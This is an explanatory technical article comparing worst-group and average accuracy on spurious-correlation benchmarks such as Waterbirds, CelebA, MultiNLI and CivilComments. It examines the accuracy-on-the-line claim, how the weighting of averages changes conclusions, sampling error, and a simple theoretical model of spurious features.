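# Worst-group and average accuracy on spurious-correlation benchmarks

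## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy-on-the-line claim

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, one label from a fixed set. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly, but a high average can hide a failure on a small part of the data. If most of the gulls in a training set have the sea behind them, a network can learn to identify gulls by the sea. It will then do well on most photographs and badly on gulls in a wood. The usual measure of this failure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group when the test data is divided into groups. Much of the research looks for ways to raise worst-group accuracy. A more basic question is whether it rises anyway as average accuracy rises. If it does, anyone who wants a model that works well on rare cases can pick the one with the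 highest average accuracy, without knowing the groups.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, reported a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds on Waterbirds, a dataset they created. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group, where random guessing between the two labels would give 50%. The network fit even the rare training images, with 100% training accuracy on every group, but generalized poorly to new images of the same rare kind. The same training procedure gave 94.8% average and 41.1% worst-group accuracy on a face dataset, and 82.5% average and 65.7% worst-group accuracy on a dataset of sentence pairs.

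### Definitions

The label is the right answer, here "waterbird" or "landbird". A core feature, here the bird itself, defines the label. A spurious attribute, here the background, correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this distinction by modeling every input as generated from core features, whose relation to the label stays fixed, and attributes, whose frequencies can differ between training and test data.

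A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. In the majority groups the spurious attribute points to the right label (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and in the minority groups it points to the wrong one. A model's accuracy on group g, acc(g), is the share of test examples in that group that it classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest acc(g).

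Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest accuracy a model can have on any test set that mixes the same groups in different proportions. Accuracy on such a test set is the sum of q(g) × acc(g) over all groups, where the weights q(g) are the new proportions and add up to 1. This sum is never below the smallest acc(g), and it equals that value when the test set contains only the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues make the same argument for the loss, a number that grows as a model's prediction moves away from the right label.

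Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a network to reduce its average loss over the training set. Every example counts equally, so a group of a few dozen images has little influence on the result. Practitioners usually start with a network already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and continue training it on the task at hand (fine-tuning). The ResNet-50 above was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For text, the usual choice is BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

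### The four benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, are labeled waterbirds, and all other species are labeled landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds with each label appear on the matching background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure accuracy on. The published average accuracy for this dataset therefore weights the groups by their shares of the training set.

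CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, labeled as male or female. The smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. Crowdworkers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, so the spurious attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Three labels and two attribute values give six groups. The smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs.

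The following table gives the size of each group and the accuracy of standard training on it. The group sizes come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). That paper's Waterbirds entries swap "land" and "water", so the table switches them back. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report the accuracies in *Just Train Twice*. They chose their training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

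| Benchmark | Group | Training examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| | landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |
| CelebA | not blond, male | 66,874 | 99.3% |
| | not blond, female | 71,629 | 95.1% |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 89.1% |
| | blond, male | 1,387 | 47.2% |
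| MultiNLI | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 94.5% |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 86.1% |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 81.8% |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 80.4% |
| | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 77.0% |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 67.9% |

Waterbirds fits the standard account of spurious correlation. The two majority groups make up 95% of the training images, so a classifier that used only the background would get 95% of them right and every minority-group image wrong. The trained network does much better on the minority groups, but the gap of more than 20 points still separates images with misleading backgrounds from the rest.

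CelebA fits less well. Non-blond women are a minority group by the definition above, since being female goes with being blond, yet they are the largest group in the dataset. In the training set, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond. Gender therefore changes the odds of being blond, but the best guess from gender alone is always "not blond". Accuracy on blond men is low partly because blond hair is rare, appearing in only 15% of the training images. Consistent with this, accuracy is lower on both blond groups than on both non-blond groups.

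In MultiNLI, only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word. Of those pairs, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. This affects the model, which recognizes 94.5% of contradictions that contain a negation word but 77.0% of those that do not, although it saw five times as many without one in training. The worst group is not the smallest one, and with three labels it is unclear how to divide the groups into majority and minority. Liu and colleagues decline to do so for this dataset. Yang and colleagues, who sort benchmarks by type of imbalance, place Waterbirds and CelebA under spurious correlation but MultiNLI only under attribute imbalance, meaning that one value of the attribute is much rarer than the other. A result that holds on Waterbirds may therefore fail on MultiNLI without the two findings being inconsistent.

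### Two versions of CivilComments

The fourth benchmark, CivilComments, consists of comments from online forums, and the task is to label each as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. Annotators recorded mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. Researchers use these annotations to define groups in two ways.

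In the coarse version, the attribute is whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. Combined with the two labels, this gives four groups that do not overlap. Idrissi and colleagues count 90,337 non-toxic and 17,784 toxic training comments that mention an identity, and 148,186 non-toxic and 12,731 toxic ones that mention none. The toxic share is 16.4% among comments that mention an identity and 7.9% among the rest, so here too the attribute changes the odds, but "non-toxic" is still the best guess for both.

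The version in WILDS, a collection of datasets for studying shifts between training and test data, pairs each of the eight identities with each of the two labels, which gives 16 groups. The groups overlap, so a toxic comment about Muslim women belongs to two of them. A comment that mentions no identity belongs to none. Liu and colleagues scored their models on these 16 groups. Standard training gave 92.6% accuracy on average and 57.4% on the worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians. Accuracy on the other toxic groups was at most 74.6%, and on the non-toxic groups it ranged from 74.6%, for comments that mention Black people, to 96.3%, for comments that mention Christians.

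Worst-group scores from the two versions are not comparable, because the same predictions can give a different worst-group accuracy on each. The coarse version pools all toxic comments that mention an identity into one group, which can hide a weak result for one religion. Its smallest group, toxic comments that mention no identity, has no counterpart among the 16. The distinction is easy to miss because a single experiment can use both versions. Liu and colleagues trained group DRO, a method that minimizes the loss of the worst group, on the four coarse groups because it does not work with overlapping groups, and then scored it on the 16. Scores on the dataset that Yang and colleagues list need the same caution, because it has 148,304 training comments, compared with 269,038 in the coarse version, and a smallest group of 1,003.

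### Accuracy on the line

The claim that average accuracy might be enough comes from work on a broader problem. A model seldom meets exactly the kind of data on which it was trained. Satellite images from next year differ from last year's, and a new hospital stains its tissue slides in its own way. Older theory put limits on how far accuracy could change under such a shift, but the limits were wide, and within them two models with equal accuracy on familiar data might differ greatly on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that on many shifts they hardly differ at all. Their procedure has three steps:

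1. Train many models on data from one source, varying the architecture, the settings, the random seed and the amount of training data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on two test sets, one from the same source and one from the shifted source.
3. Plot every model as a point, with the familiar accuracy on the horizontal axis and the shifted accuracy on the vertical axis, and look at the pattern.

The axes use a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the value below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 60.0% becomes 0.25 and 97.3% becomes 1.93. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so the step from 97% to 98% is more than six times as long as the step from 60% to 61%. This suits accuracies because the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove, and because a quantity that cannot exceed 100% cannot follow a rising straight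 line forever. The choice of scale modestly affects the strength of the fits, which for two of the shifts rises from 0.98 on ordinary axes to 1.0, after rounding, on probit axes.

On these axes the points fall close to a straight line, as measured by R-squared, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to collect a matching test set using the same method. A standard network's accuracy is eight or nine percentage points lower on CIFAR-10.1, yet the line through 1,060 models has an R-squared of 0.995. For ImageNet and its own re-collected test set, R-squared is 0.996 across 219 models. Nearest-neighbor methods and random forests lie on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern networks. Longer training, more training data from the same source and different settings move a model along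 the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues limit their explicit conjecture to particular shifts, including the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, and to models that come from standard training on the original data. For these, they conjecture that a line on the probit scale predicts shifted accuracy to within one percentage point. They also give a theorem showing that such lines arise in an artificial setting with normally distributed data. If the pattern held for every shift and model, one could choose a model for unfamiliar conditions by taking the one with the best accuracy on familiar data.

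They also report clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumors in tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not help. When they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R-squared was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Fine-tuned ImageNet networks fell on the same line as other models for the CIFAR-10 re-collections and for satellite images, but on a different line for wildlife photographs from camera traps. This last result matters for the four benchmarks above, where fine-tuning a pretrained network is the normal practice.

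A high R-squared is also limited as evidence because it grows with the spread of the models' accuracies. The CIFAR-10 collection runs from linear classifiers on raw pixels to strong networks, and a line can fit that range almost perfectly without showing how the best few models rank. Fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds tend to cluster near the top of the average-accuracy scale, where the fit is least informative.

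### From the worst region to the worst group

One of the satellite results, on FMoW-WILDS, includes a worst-group measure. Models assign each image in this dataset one of 62 kinds of land or building use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted test images from 2016 to 2018. Miller and colleagues scored models on the shifted images by average accuracy and by accuracy in the worst of five world regions, which was generally Africa. The summary fit for this dataset, across 162 models, has an R-squared of 0.984, and R-squared was at least 0.98 for both scores. When they varied the settings, the training time and the amount of data, R-squared stayed above 0.99 for the average and above 0.91 for the worst region. So taking a minimum over groups does not by itself break the linear relationship, even though the worst region may in principle change from one model to the next.

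However, each FMoW region contains images with many different labels, unlike a Waterbirds group such as waterbirds on land. A model that gets better at recognizing airports in Europe will probably get better at recognizing them in Africa too. In Waterbirds, the minority groups contain exactly the images whose backgrounds are associated with the wrong label, so a model that relies more on the background can gain accuracy on the majority groups and lose it on the minority groups in the same step. The FMoW groups do not create this tradeoff between average and worst-group accuracy.

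Miller and colleagues do not include Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI or CivilComments in their main experiments or appendices, although CivilComments belongs to the same WILDS collection as the satellite, wildlife and tissue data they use. The closest they come is a short discussion of earlier work on what they call sub-population shift, in which a model that learned "dog" from some breeds has to recognize others. Two earlier studies, one of eight networks and one of 13, found roughly linear trends on such shifts. These shifts are difficult because the breeds are new, but no attribute that helped in training points to the wrong label.

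The accuracy-on-the-line claim can be applied to groups by putting accuracy on the training distribution on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the least favorable remixing of the groups on the vertical axis. Two published results give a first reason to doubt that the claim holds here. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of network on Waterbirds as Sagawa and colleagues, with the same learning rate and the same penalty on large weights, but they used batches of 64 images instead of 128 and stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation data was highest. Both models averaged 97.3%, but worst-group accuracy was 72.6% for Liu and colleagues and 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues. Chance in the test set cannot easily explain this 12.6-point gap, since the standard deviation that Sagawa and colleagues give for a similar model is about two points. A trend line could explain it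 only if the line were almost vertical, because the two averages are the same after rounding. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings and reached 85.5% on the worst group with standard training.

These results make it hard to believe that a line fits Waterbirds to within one percentage point. They do not rule out a looser relation, because a clear upward trend across hundreds of models could contain many such pairs. It is still unclear whether worst-group accuracy on the four benchmarks follows average accuracy across many models and, if so, whether the relation is approximately linear.

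## How average accuracy is calculated on each benchmark

Whether worst-group accuracy rises with average accuracy depends partly on how the average is calculated. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' standard-training model averages 97.3% by one method and 85.9% by another. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the same two methods give nearly identical results.

When the groups do not overlap and together cover the whole dataset, any average is a weighted sum of the group accuracies, just like accuracy on a remixed test set. Researchers use three sets of weights:

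- The training-weighted average uses each group's share of the training set. It estimates accuracy on new data with the same mix of groups as the training data.
- The test-set average uses each group's share of the test set. It equals the plain share of test examples that the model classifies correctly, so calculating it takes no group labels.
- The group-balanced average gives every group the same weight, which is 1/4 with four groups. Yang and colleagues call it adjusted accuracy.

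The three averages differ widely in how much the worst group contributes to them.

### Why Waterbirds needs a choice

Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. If Sagawa and colleagues had kept the training proportions, only about 64 of the 1,284 waterbirds in the test set would have been on land, too few for a good estimate of accuracy on that group. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by 3.5 to 1, so the test-set average is not the group-balanced average either.

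| Group | Training images | Training share | Test images | Test share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% |
| waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% |

The test counts come from *ExMap* (2024), and *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) gives the same ones. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,225 test images for each landbird group, but only 2,255 fits the total of 5,794.

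Because of this difference, the plain share of correct test predictions does not measure accuracy on data like the training data, so Sagawa and colleagues report the training-weighted average. LaBonte and colleagues do the same, as does *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022). In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues also use this average because they want the mean to represent performance on the training distribution. Liu and colleagues evidently did too, since weighting their four published group accuracies by the training shares gives exactly their published average of 97.3%, while weighting them by the test shares gives 85.9%.

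Other papers report plain test accuracy, the share of all test samples classified correctly. Yang and colleagues define average accuracy this way, and the Waterbirds averages in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) are also consistent with this definition. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) describes its figure as the average on the official test set, which suggests plain test accuracy. Vysogorets and colleagues report both averages. Their main results use the training-weighted average, for comparison with earlier papers, and an appendix gives plain test accuracy, which they call more standard.

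A classifier that used only the background would have a training-weighted average of 95.0% and an unweighted test-set average of 50.0%. An average of 92% is therefore weak in a paper that reports the training-weighted average but strong in one that reports the unweighted average.

Testing the accuracy-on-the-line claim requires the training-weighted average. Half of the images in the Waterbirds test set have a misleading background, so plotting worst-group accuracy against the test-set average compares it with accuracy on data that has already shifted from the training distribution.

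### The other three benchmarks

Group proportions differ only slightly across CelebA's official training, validation and test sets. Non-blond women make up 44.0% of the training set and 48.9% of the test set, and blond men make up 0.85% and 0.90%. Using the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for standard training, the average weighted by training-set proportions is 95.6%, and the test-set average is 95.5%. The group-balanced average is only 82.7%, because blond men, for whom accuracy is 47.2%, count for a quarter of it.

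Group proportions in the MultiNLI training and test sets match even more closely. The official test set is available only through online leaderboards, which do not show accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the public training and development data, shuffled it and split it 50–20–30 into training, validation and test sets. For Liu and colleagues' standard-training model, the training-weighted and test-set averages are both 82.4%, and the group-balanced average is only slightly lower, at 81.3%.

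In the four-group version of CivilComments, each group's share of the training set is within one percentage point of its share of the test set. The formula does not work for the version with 16 overlapping groups, because it would count a comment that mentions two identities twice and leave out the 61% of test comments that mention none. The overall share of correct predictions can still be calculated, but it depends mostly on comments outside every group. It could in principle be lower than worst-group accuracy, if a model did badly on those comments.

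### Two models that change places

Two invented models show how much the weights can matter on Waterbirds. Model A resembles a model from standard training, with high accuracy on the majority groups and low accuracy on waterbirds on land. Model B is a little worse on both majority groups and much better on both minority groups. The table also includes the background-only classifier and the standard-training model of Liu and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

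| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Training-weighted | Test-set | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99 | 80 | 95 | 60 | 96.9 | 86.8 | 83.5 |
| Model B | 94 | 91 | 93 | 90 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Background only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 99.3 | 73.3 | 96.3 | 72.6 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 85.4 |

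Model A is ahead by 3.3 points on the training-weighted average, and model B is ahead by 5.4 points on the test-set average. Most of the reversal comes from the landbird groups. Model B is 5 points less accurate on landbirds on land, which reduces its average relative to model A's by 3.6 points with the training weight of 73% and by 1.9 points with the test weight of 39%. It is 11 points more accurate on landbirds on water, which adds 0.4 points with the training weight and 4.3 points with the test weight.

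The two minority groups together have a weight of 5% in the training-weighted average and 50% in the test-set average. A one-point loss on each majority group therefore cancels a 19-point gain on each minority group in the training-weighted average, but only a one-point gain in the test-set average. A plot of only these two models would show worst-group accuracy either falling or rising as average accuracy rises, depending on which average is used.

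The choice of weights can also change the conclusion drawn about a real model. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* reports a test of one trained Waterbirds classifier on two altered versions of 1,000 test images. One version kept only the regions that the classifier's own preprocessing had retained (the foreground, roughly the bird), and the other kept only the rest (the background). The published averages, 84.1% for the foreground and 61.3% for the background, suggest that the classifier depends mainly on the bird. Weighting the same group accuracies by each group's share of the training data gives about 88.4% for the foreground and 89.1% for the background, a tie given the sample size. Worst-group accuracy was 78.1% with the foreground and 30.3% with the background, a difference that does not show up in the training-weighted averages.

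Vysogorets and colleagues encountered the problem while evaluating data pruning, which removes part of a training set to save computation. Their method removes more examples from the groups that a preliminary model classifies more accurately, so heavy pruning leaves a set with a high proportion of minority-group images. When they kept 40% of the data or less, the training-weighted average dropped sharply. But the version of their method that prunes at random within groups remained strong relative to its competitors when the same models were scored by the share of correct test predictions, which weights the groups differently.

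### Correlation by arithmetic

Raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 90%, with everything else fixed, adds 0.35 points to the training-weighted average, 3.3 points to the test-set average and 7.5 points to the group-balanced average. The training-weighted average therefore barely changes with accuracy on the smallest group. In an extreme case reported by Sagawa and colleagues, a model trained with the standard method and one trained with group DRO had averages of 93.8% and 93.2% after a single pass through the Waterbirds training data, but their worst-group accuracies were 6.7% and 86.0%.

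The group-balanced average has the opposite problem. Since the worst group makes up a quarter of it, the two numbers will correlate even if accuracy on the worst group has nothing to do with accuracy on the rest of the data. The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the same group is the worst one for every model. Let w be its weight, s its standard deviation across models, and r the standard deviation of accuracy on all the other data, averaged with the remaining weights. If the two accuracies vary independently, then

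R-squared = (w × s)² / [(w × s)² + ((1 − w) × r)²]

Suppose that, across models, accuracy on waterbirds on land has a standard deviation of 10 points, accuracy on the rest has one of 2 points, and the two are uncorrelated. These values are only illustrative, but the ratio is plausible because worst-group accuracy varies far more than average accuracy on this dataset. R-squared between accuracy on waterbirds on land and average accuracy is then 0.003 for the training-weighted average, 0.28 for the test-set average and 0.74 for the group-balanced average. A scatter plot against the group-balanced average could therefore show a convincing line even when accuracy on waterbirds on land is unrelated to accuracy on the rest.

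When they discuss accuracy on the line, Yang and colleagues plot worst-group accuracy against adjusted accuracy, which also includes the worst group. A fairer test would plot it against accuracy on the other groups, or against the training-weighted average, where the worst group has negligible weight. On CelebA the plain average is enough, since blond men are less than 1% of the test set.

The calculation also assumes that the worst group stays the same, but on Waterbirds it often changes. For the standard-training model of Liu and colleagues, the worst group is waterbirds on land, by 0.7 points. For the unaltered images in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, it is landbirds on water, at 70.5%, compared with 77.0% for waterbirds on land. Training choices can also change which groups do well. Sagawa and colleagues tried a version of group DRO with a setting that favors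 small groups, and when they set it too high, accuracy rose for waterbirds on land but fell for landbirds on land.

The slope of worst-group accuracy against average accuracy changes when a different group becomes the worst. If model A improves on waterbirds on land, its worst-group accuracy rises by the same amount until it reaches 80%. Landbirds on water are then the worst group, so further improvement on waterbirds on land raises every average but not worst-group accuracy. A straight line can therefore fit many models poorly even where each group's accuracy is a linear function of the average.

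### Sampling error

Worst-group accuracy is noisier than average accuracy because it depends on fewer examples. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set contains n examples of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n).

Sampling error is most severe on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues count only 180 blond men among its 19,962 test images, so each of those images changes the group's accuracy by 0.56 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues report 47.8% worst-group accuracy for their tuned standard-training model. The standard error calculated from 180 images is 3.7 points, matching their published figure, and the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 55%. Their group DRO model has a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The standard errors for the two models' average accuracies are only 0.2 points.

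Standard errors are smaller on the other benchmarks. At the worst-group accuracies Liu and colleagues report, the standard error is 1.8 points for the 642 waterbirds on land and 1.4 points for the 1,148 neutral MultiNLI pairs with a negation word. The smallest test group in the coarse version of CivilComments has 6,455 comments, so its standard error is below 0.7 points at any accuracy. In the Waterbirds model of Liu and colleagues, the two minority groups differ by only 0.7 points in accuracy, which is well within sampling error, so it is uncertain which group is the worst.

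The error bars in many papers do not include sampling error. Yang and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds and report the standard deviation across runs. For standard training on CelebA, they report a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the sampling error with 180 images is 3.7 points. All three runs are tested on the same 180 images of men, so the standard deviation does not reflect whether those images happen to be easy or hard to classify. On Waterbirds, the randomness of training is the bigger concern, because the standard deviation across runs was 4.7 points, larger than the sampling error.

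Comparisons between models are more precise when the models share a test set. If two models made independent errors on the 180 images, the gap between them would have to be about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Models usually fail on many of the same images, so a smaller gap can be enough, but checking this requires their predictions on each image. Independent errors also weaken the fit in scatter plots. Suppose that true accuracy on blond men had a standard deviation of 5 points across models and each measurement had an independent error of 3.7 points. Even a perfect predictor of true accuracy would then reach an R-squared of only about 0.65. Errors that all models share would move all the points up or down together and weaken the fit less.

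Taking the minimum makes measured worst-group accuracy too low on average when several groups have similar true accuracies, because the lowest measured value is likely to have fallen below its group's true accuracy by chance. If a CelebA model had a true accuracy of 90% on both blond men and blond women, the lower of the two measured values would average about 0.9 points below 90%. The shortfall would grow with more groups of similar accuracy. Standard training on CelebA leaves blond men more than 40 points behind every other group, so its worst-group accuracy has practically no such bias. The bias therefore slightly understates the advantage over standard training of models that do about equally well on all groups.

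## What theory predicts about the two accuracies

In simple mathematical models of classification, one can calculate both accuracies exactly and see when they rise together. Miller and colleagues proposed such a model to explain the straight lines in their scatter plots. Making the small change of adding a spurious attribute to their model can make the line slope downward.

### A model that produces a straight line

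Miller and colleagues assume two equally common labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and inputs with d numerical features. Inputs with label 1 scatter around a mean μ and inputs with label −1 around −μ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every feature. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sign of the sum. If θ is the list of weights and ‖θ‖ its length as a vector, the classifier's accuracy on familiar data is

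accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probit scale applies its inverse, so accuracy on that scale equals the fraction in brackets, which is the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

The shift changes the mean to αμ + βΔ and the noise to γσ. The factor α strengthens or weakens the existing signal, and Δ is a random direction in which the mean moves by a distance β. Putting these values into the formula gives

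Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term is the classifier's departure from the line. Theorem 1 of the paper limits this departure. If Δ is independent of θ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the departure is no larger than

(β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The bound shrinks as d grows because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. With β/(γσ) = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.27 probit units for 100 features and 0.009 for 100,000. In a simulation with 100,000 features, the linear classifiers fell on the predicted line, as did nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests, which the theorem does not cover.

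The paper also describes changes to the model that break the linear trend. Pretraining data can carry information about Δ, so that θ is no longer independent of Δ. When Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution related to the shifted one, shifted accuracy rose and familiar accuracy fell. The trend can also break if some features are much less noisy than others. The classifier that does best on familiar data gives those features large weights, so it loses the most accuracy when the shift adds the same amount of noise to every feature. This fits the weak CIFAR-10 trend under plain random noise. Finally, an adversary who knows the classifier can choose Δ to point against θ, which makes the second term large and negative.

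### Why a spurious attribute breaks the condition

The Waterbirds backgrounds affect a classifier much as if they had been chosen to defeat it, although they were not chosen that way. Suppose that one feature measures the bird and another measures the background. Going from the majority to the minority groups shifts the background feature by twice its mean, reversing the sign of that mean, and leaves the bird feature unchanged.

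Standard training gives this feature a positive weight because it predicts the label in 95% of the training images. The term θ·Δ is then negative, and it becomes more negative as the classifier relies more on the background. Adding features would bring the term closer to zero if Δ were a random direction, but it does not here because the feature that will flip predicts the label in the training data.

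Training can favor a spurious feature even where the core features would be enough. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent relied on the spurious feature on easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed. The paper traces this to geometric and statistical skews that a spurious correlation creates in the training data.

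### A two-feature example

This example uses two features and invented numbers. The core feature has mean 2 in the direction of the correct label. The spurious feature has mean 1.5, toward the correct label in the majority groups and toward the wrong one in the minority groups. Both have noise with standard deviation s. A linear classifier weights the core feature by cos t and the spurious feature by sin t, where t is its angle to the core feature. It uses only the core feature at 0 degrees and only the spurious one at 90 degrees.

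Because cos² t + sin² t = 1, the weighted sum also has noise with standard deviation s. The accuracies are therefore

majority accuracy = Φ((2 cos t + 1.5 sin t) / s)

minority accuracy = Φ((2 cos t − 1.5 sin t) / s)

The two labels are symmetric, so minority accuracy is also worst-group accuracy. The table gives the results in percent. The average weights the majority groups by 95% and the minority groups by 5%.

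| Angle t | Majority, s = 1 | Minority, s = 1 | Average, s = 1 | Majority, s = 0.8 | Minority, s = 0.8 | Average, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| 10° | 98.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| 20° | 99.2 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 95.6 | 99.6 |
| 30° | 99.3 | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 89.0 | 99.4 |
| 45° | 99.3 | 63.8 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 67.1 | 98.3 |

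With s = 1, turning the classifier from 0 to 30 degrees raises majority accuracy from 97.7% to 99.3% and lowers minority accuracy from 97.7% to 83.7%. Average accuracy still rises, from 97.7% to 98.6%. Someone choosing by average accuracy would therefore pick the 30-degree classifier, even though it is 14 points less accurate on the minority groups.

The average rises only until about 20 degrees. Beyond that, the losses on the minority groups outweigh the gains on the majority groups, so average and minority accuracy fall together. Classifiers on opposite sides of the peak can therefore have the same average but very different minority accuracies. The average is 98.6% at both 10 and 30 degrees, but minority accuracy is 95.6% at 10 degrees and 83.7% at 30. The Waterbirds models of Liu and colleagues and of Sagawa and colleagues have equal averages and could differ in this way.

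Reducing the noise raises both accuracies. At 30 degrees, cutting s from 1 to 0.8 raises majority accuracy to 99.9% and minority accuracy to 89.0%. On the probit scale, a change in s multiplies both accuracies by the same factor, so classifiers with the same angle that differ only in noise lie exactly on a straight line through the origin, with a slope of 0.40 at 30 degrees. "Accuracy on the line" can therefore hold perfectly even though the spurious attribute has completely reversed.

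A network that measures both the bird and the background more precisely would have a lower s. More training data can also lower s. A classifier trained on few examples gives some weight to irrelevant features by chance, which dilutes the two useful features and acts like extra noise. This may be why Miller and colleagues found that more data from the same source moved models along their lines.

Worst-group accuracy therefore rises with average accuracy when the models differ mainly in noise, but falls as the average rises to its peak when they differ mainly in how much they rely on the spurious attribute. When both differ, a better network can still do worse on the minority groups. For example, changing the angle from 0 to 30 degrees and s from 1 to 0.8 raises average accuracy from 97.7% to 99.4% but lowers minority accuracy from 97.7% to 89.0%.

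Lower noise reduces minority-group accuracy if the classifier relies too heavily on the spurious feature. Beyond about 53 degrees, the classifier gets most minority examples wrong, and lower noise makes those errors more consistent. At 60 degrees, cutting the noise s from 1 to 0.8 lowers minority accuracy from 38% to 35% but raises average accuracy.

### More general results on spurious features

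A trade-off can arise even when the attribute does not reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) analyze linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. Their spurious features follow the target in both the familiar and the shifted data, but with different amounts of noise. They prove that, if the change in noise is large enough and some further assumptions hold, adding one more spurious feature to the regression lowers its expected loss on familiar data and raises it on shifted data. As with the angle t, the models being compared differ in how much they use spurious features.

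Other work looks for conditions on the shift itself. One condition, given in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the spurious correlation reverses in the shifted data or its signal becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise. According to the paper, benchmarks with a reversal do not show a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. These results also need an assumption about which models are compared. In the two-feature example, the attribute reverses completely, yet the accuracies of models that differ only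 in noise still fall exactly on a rising line.

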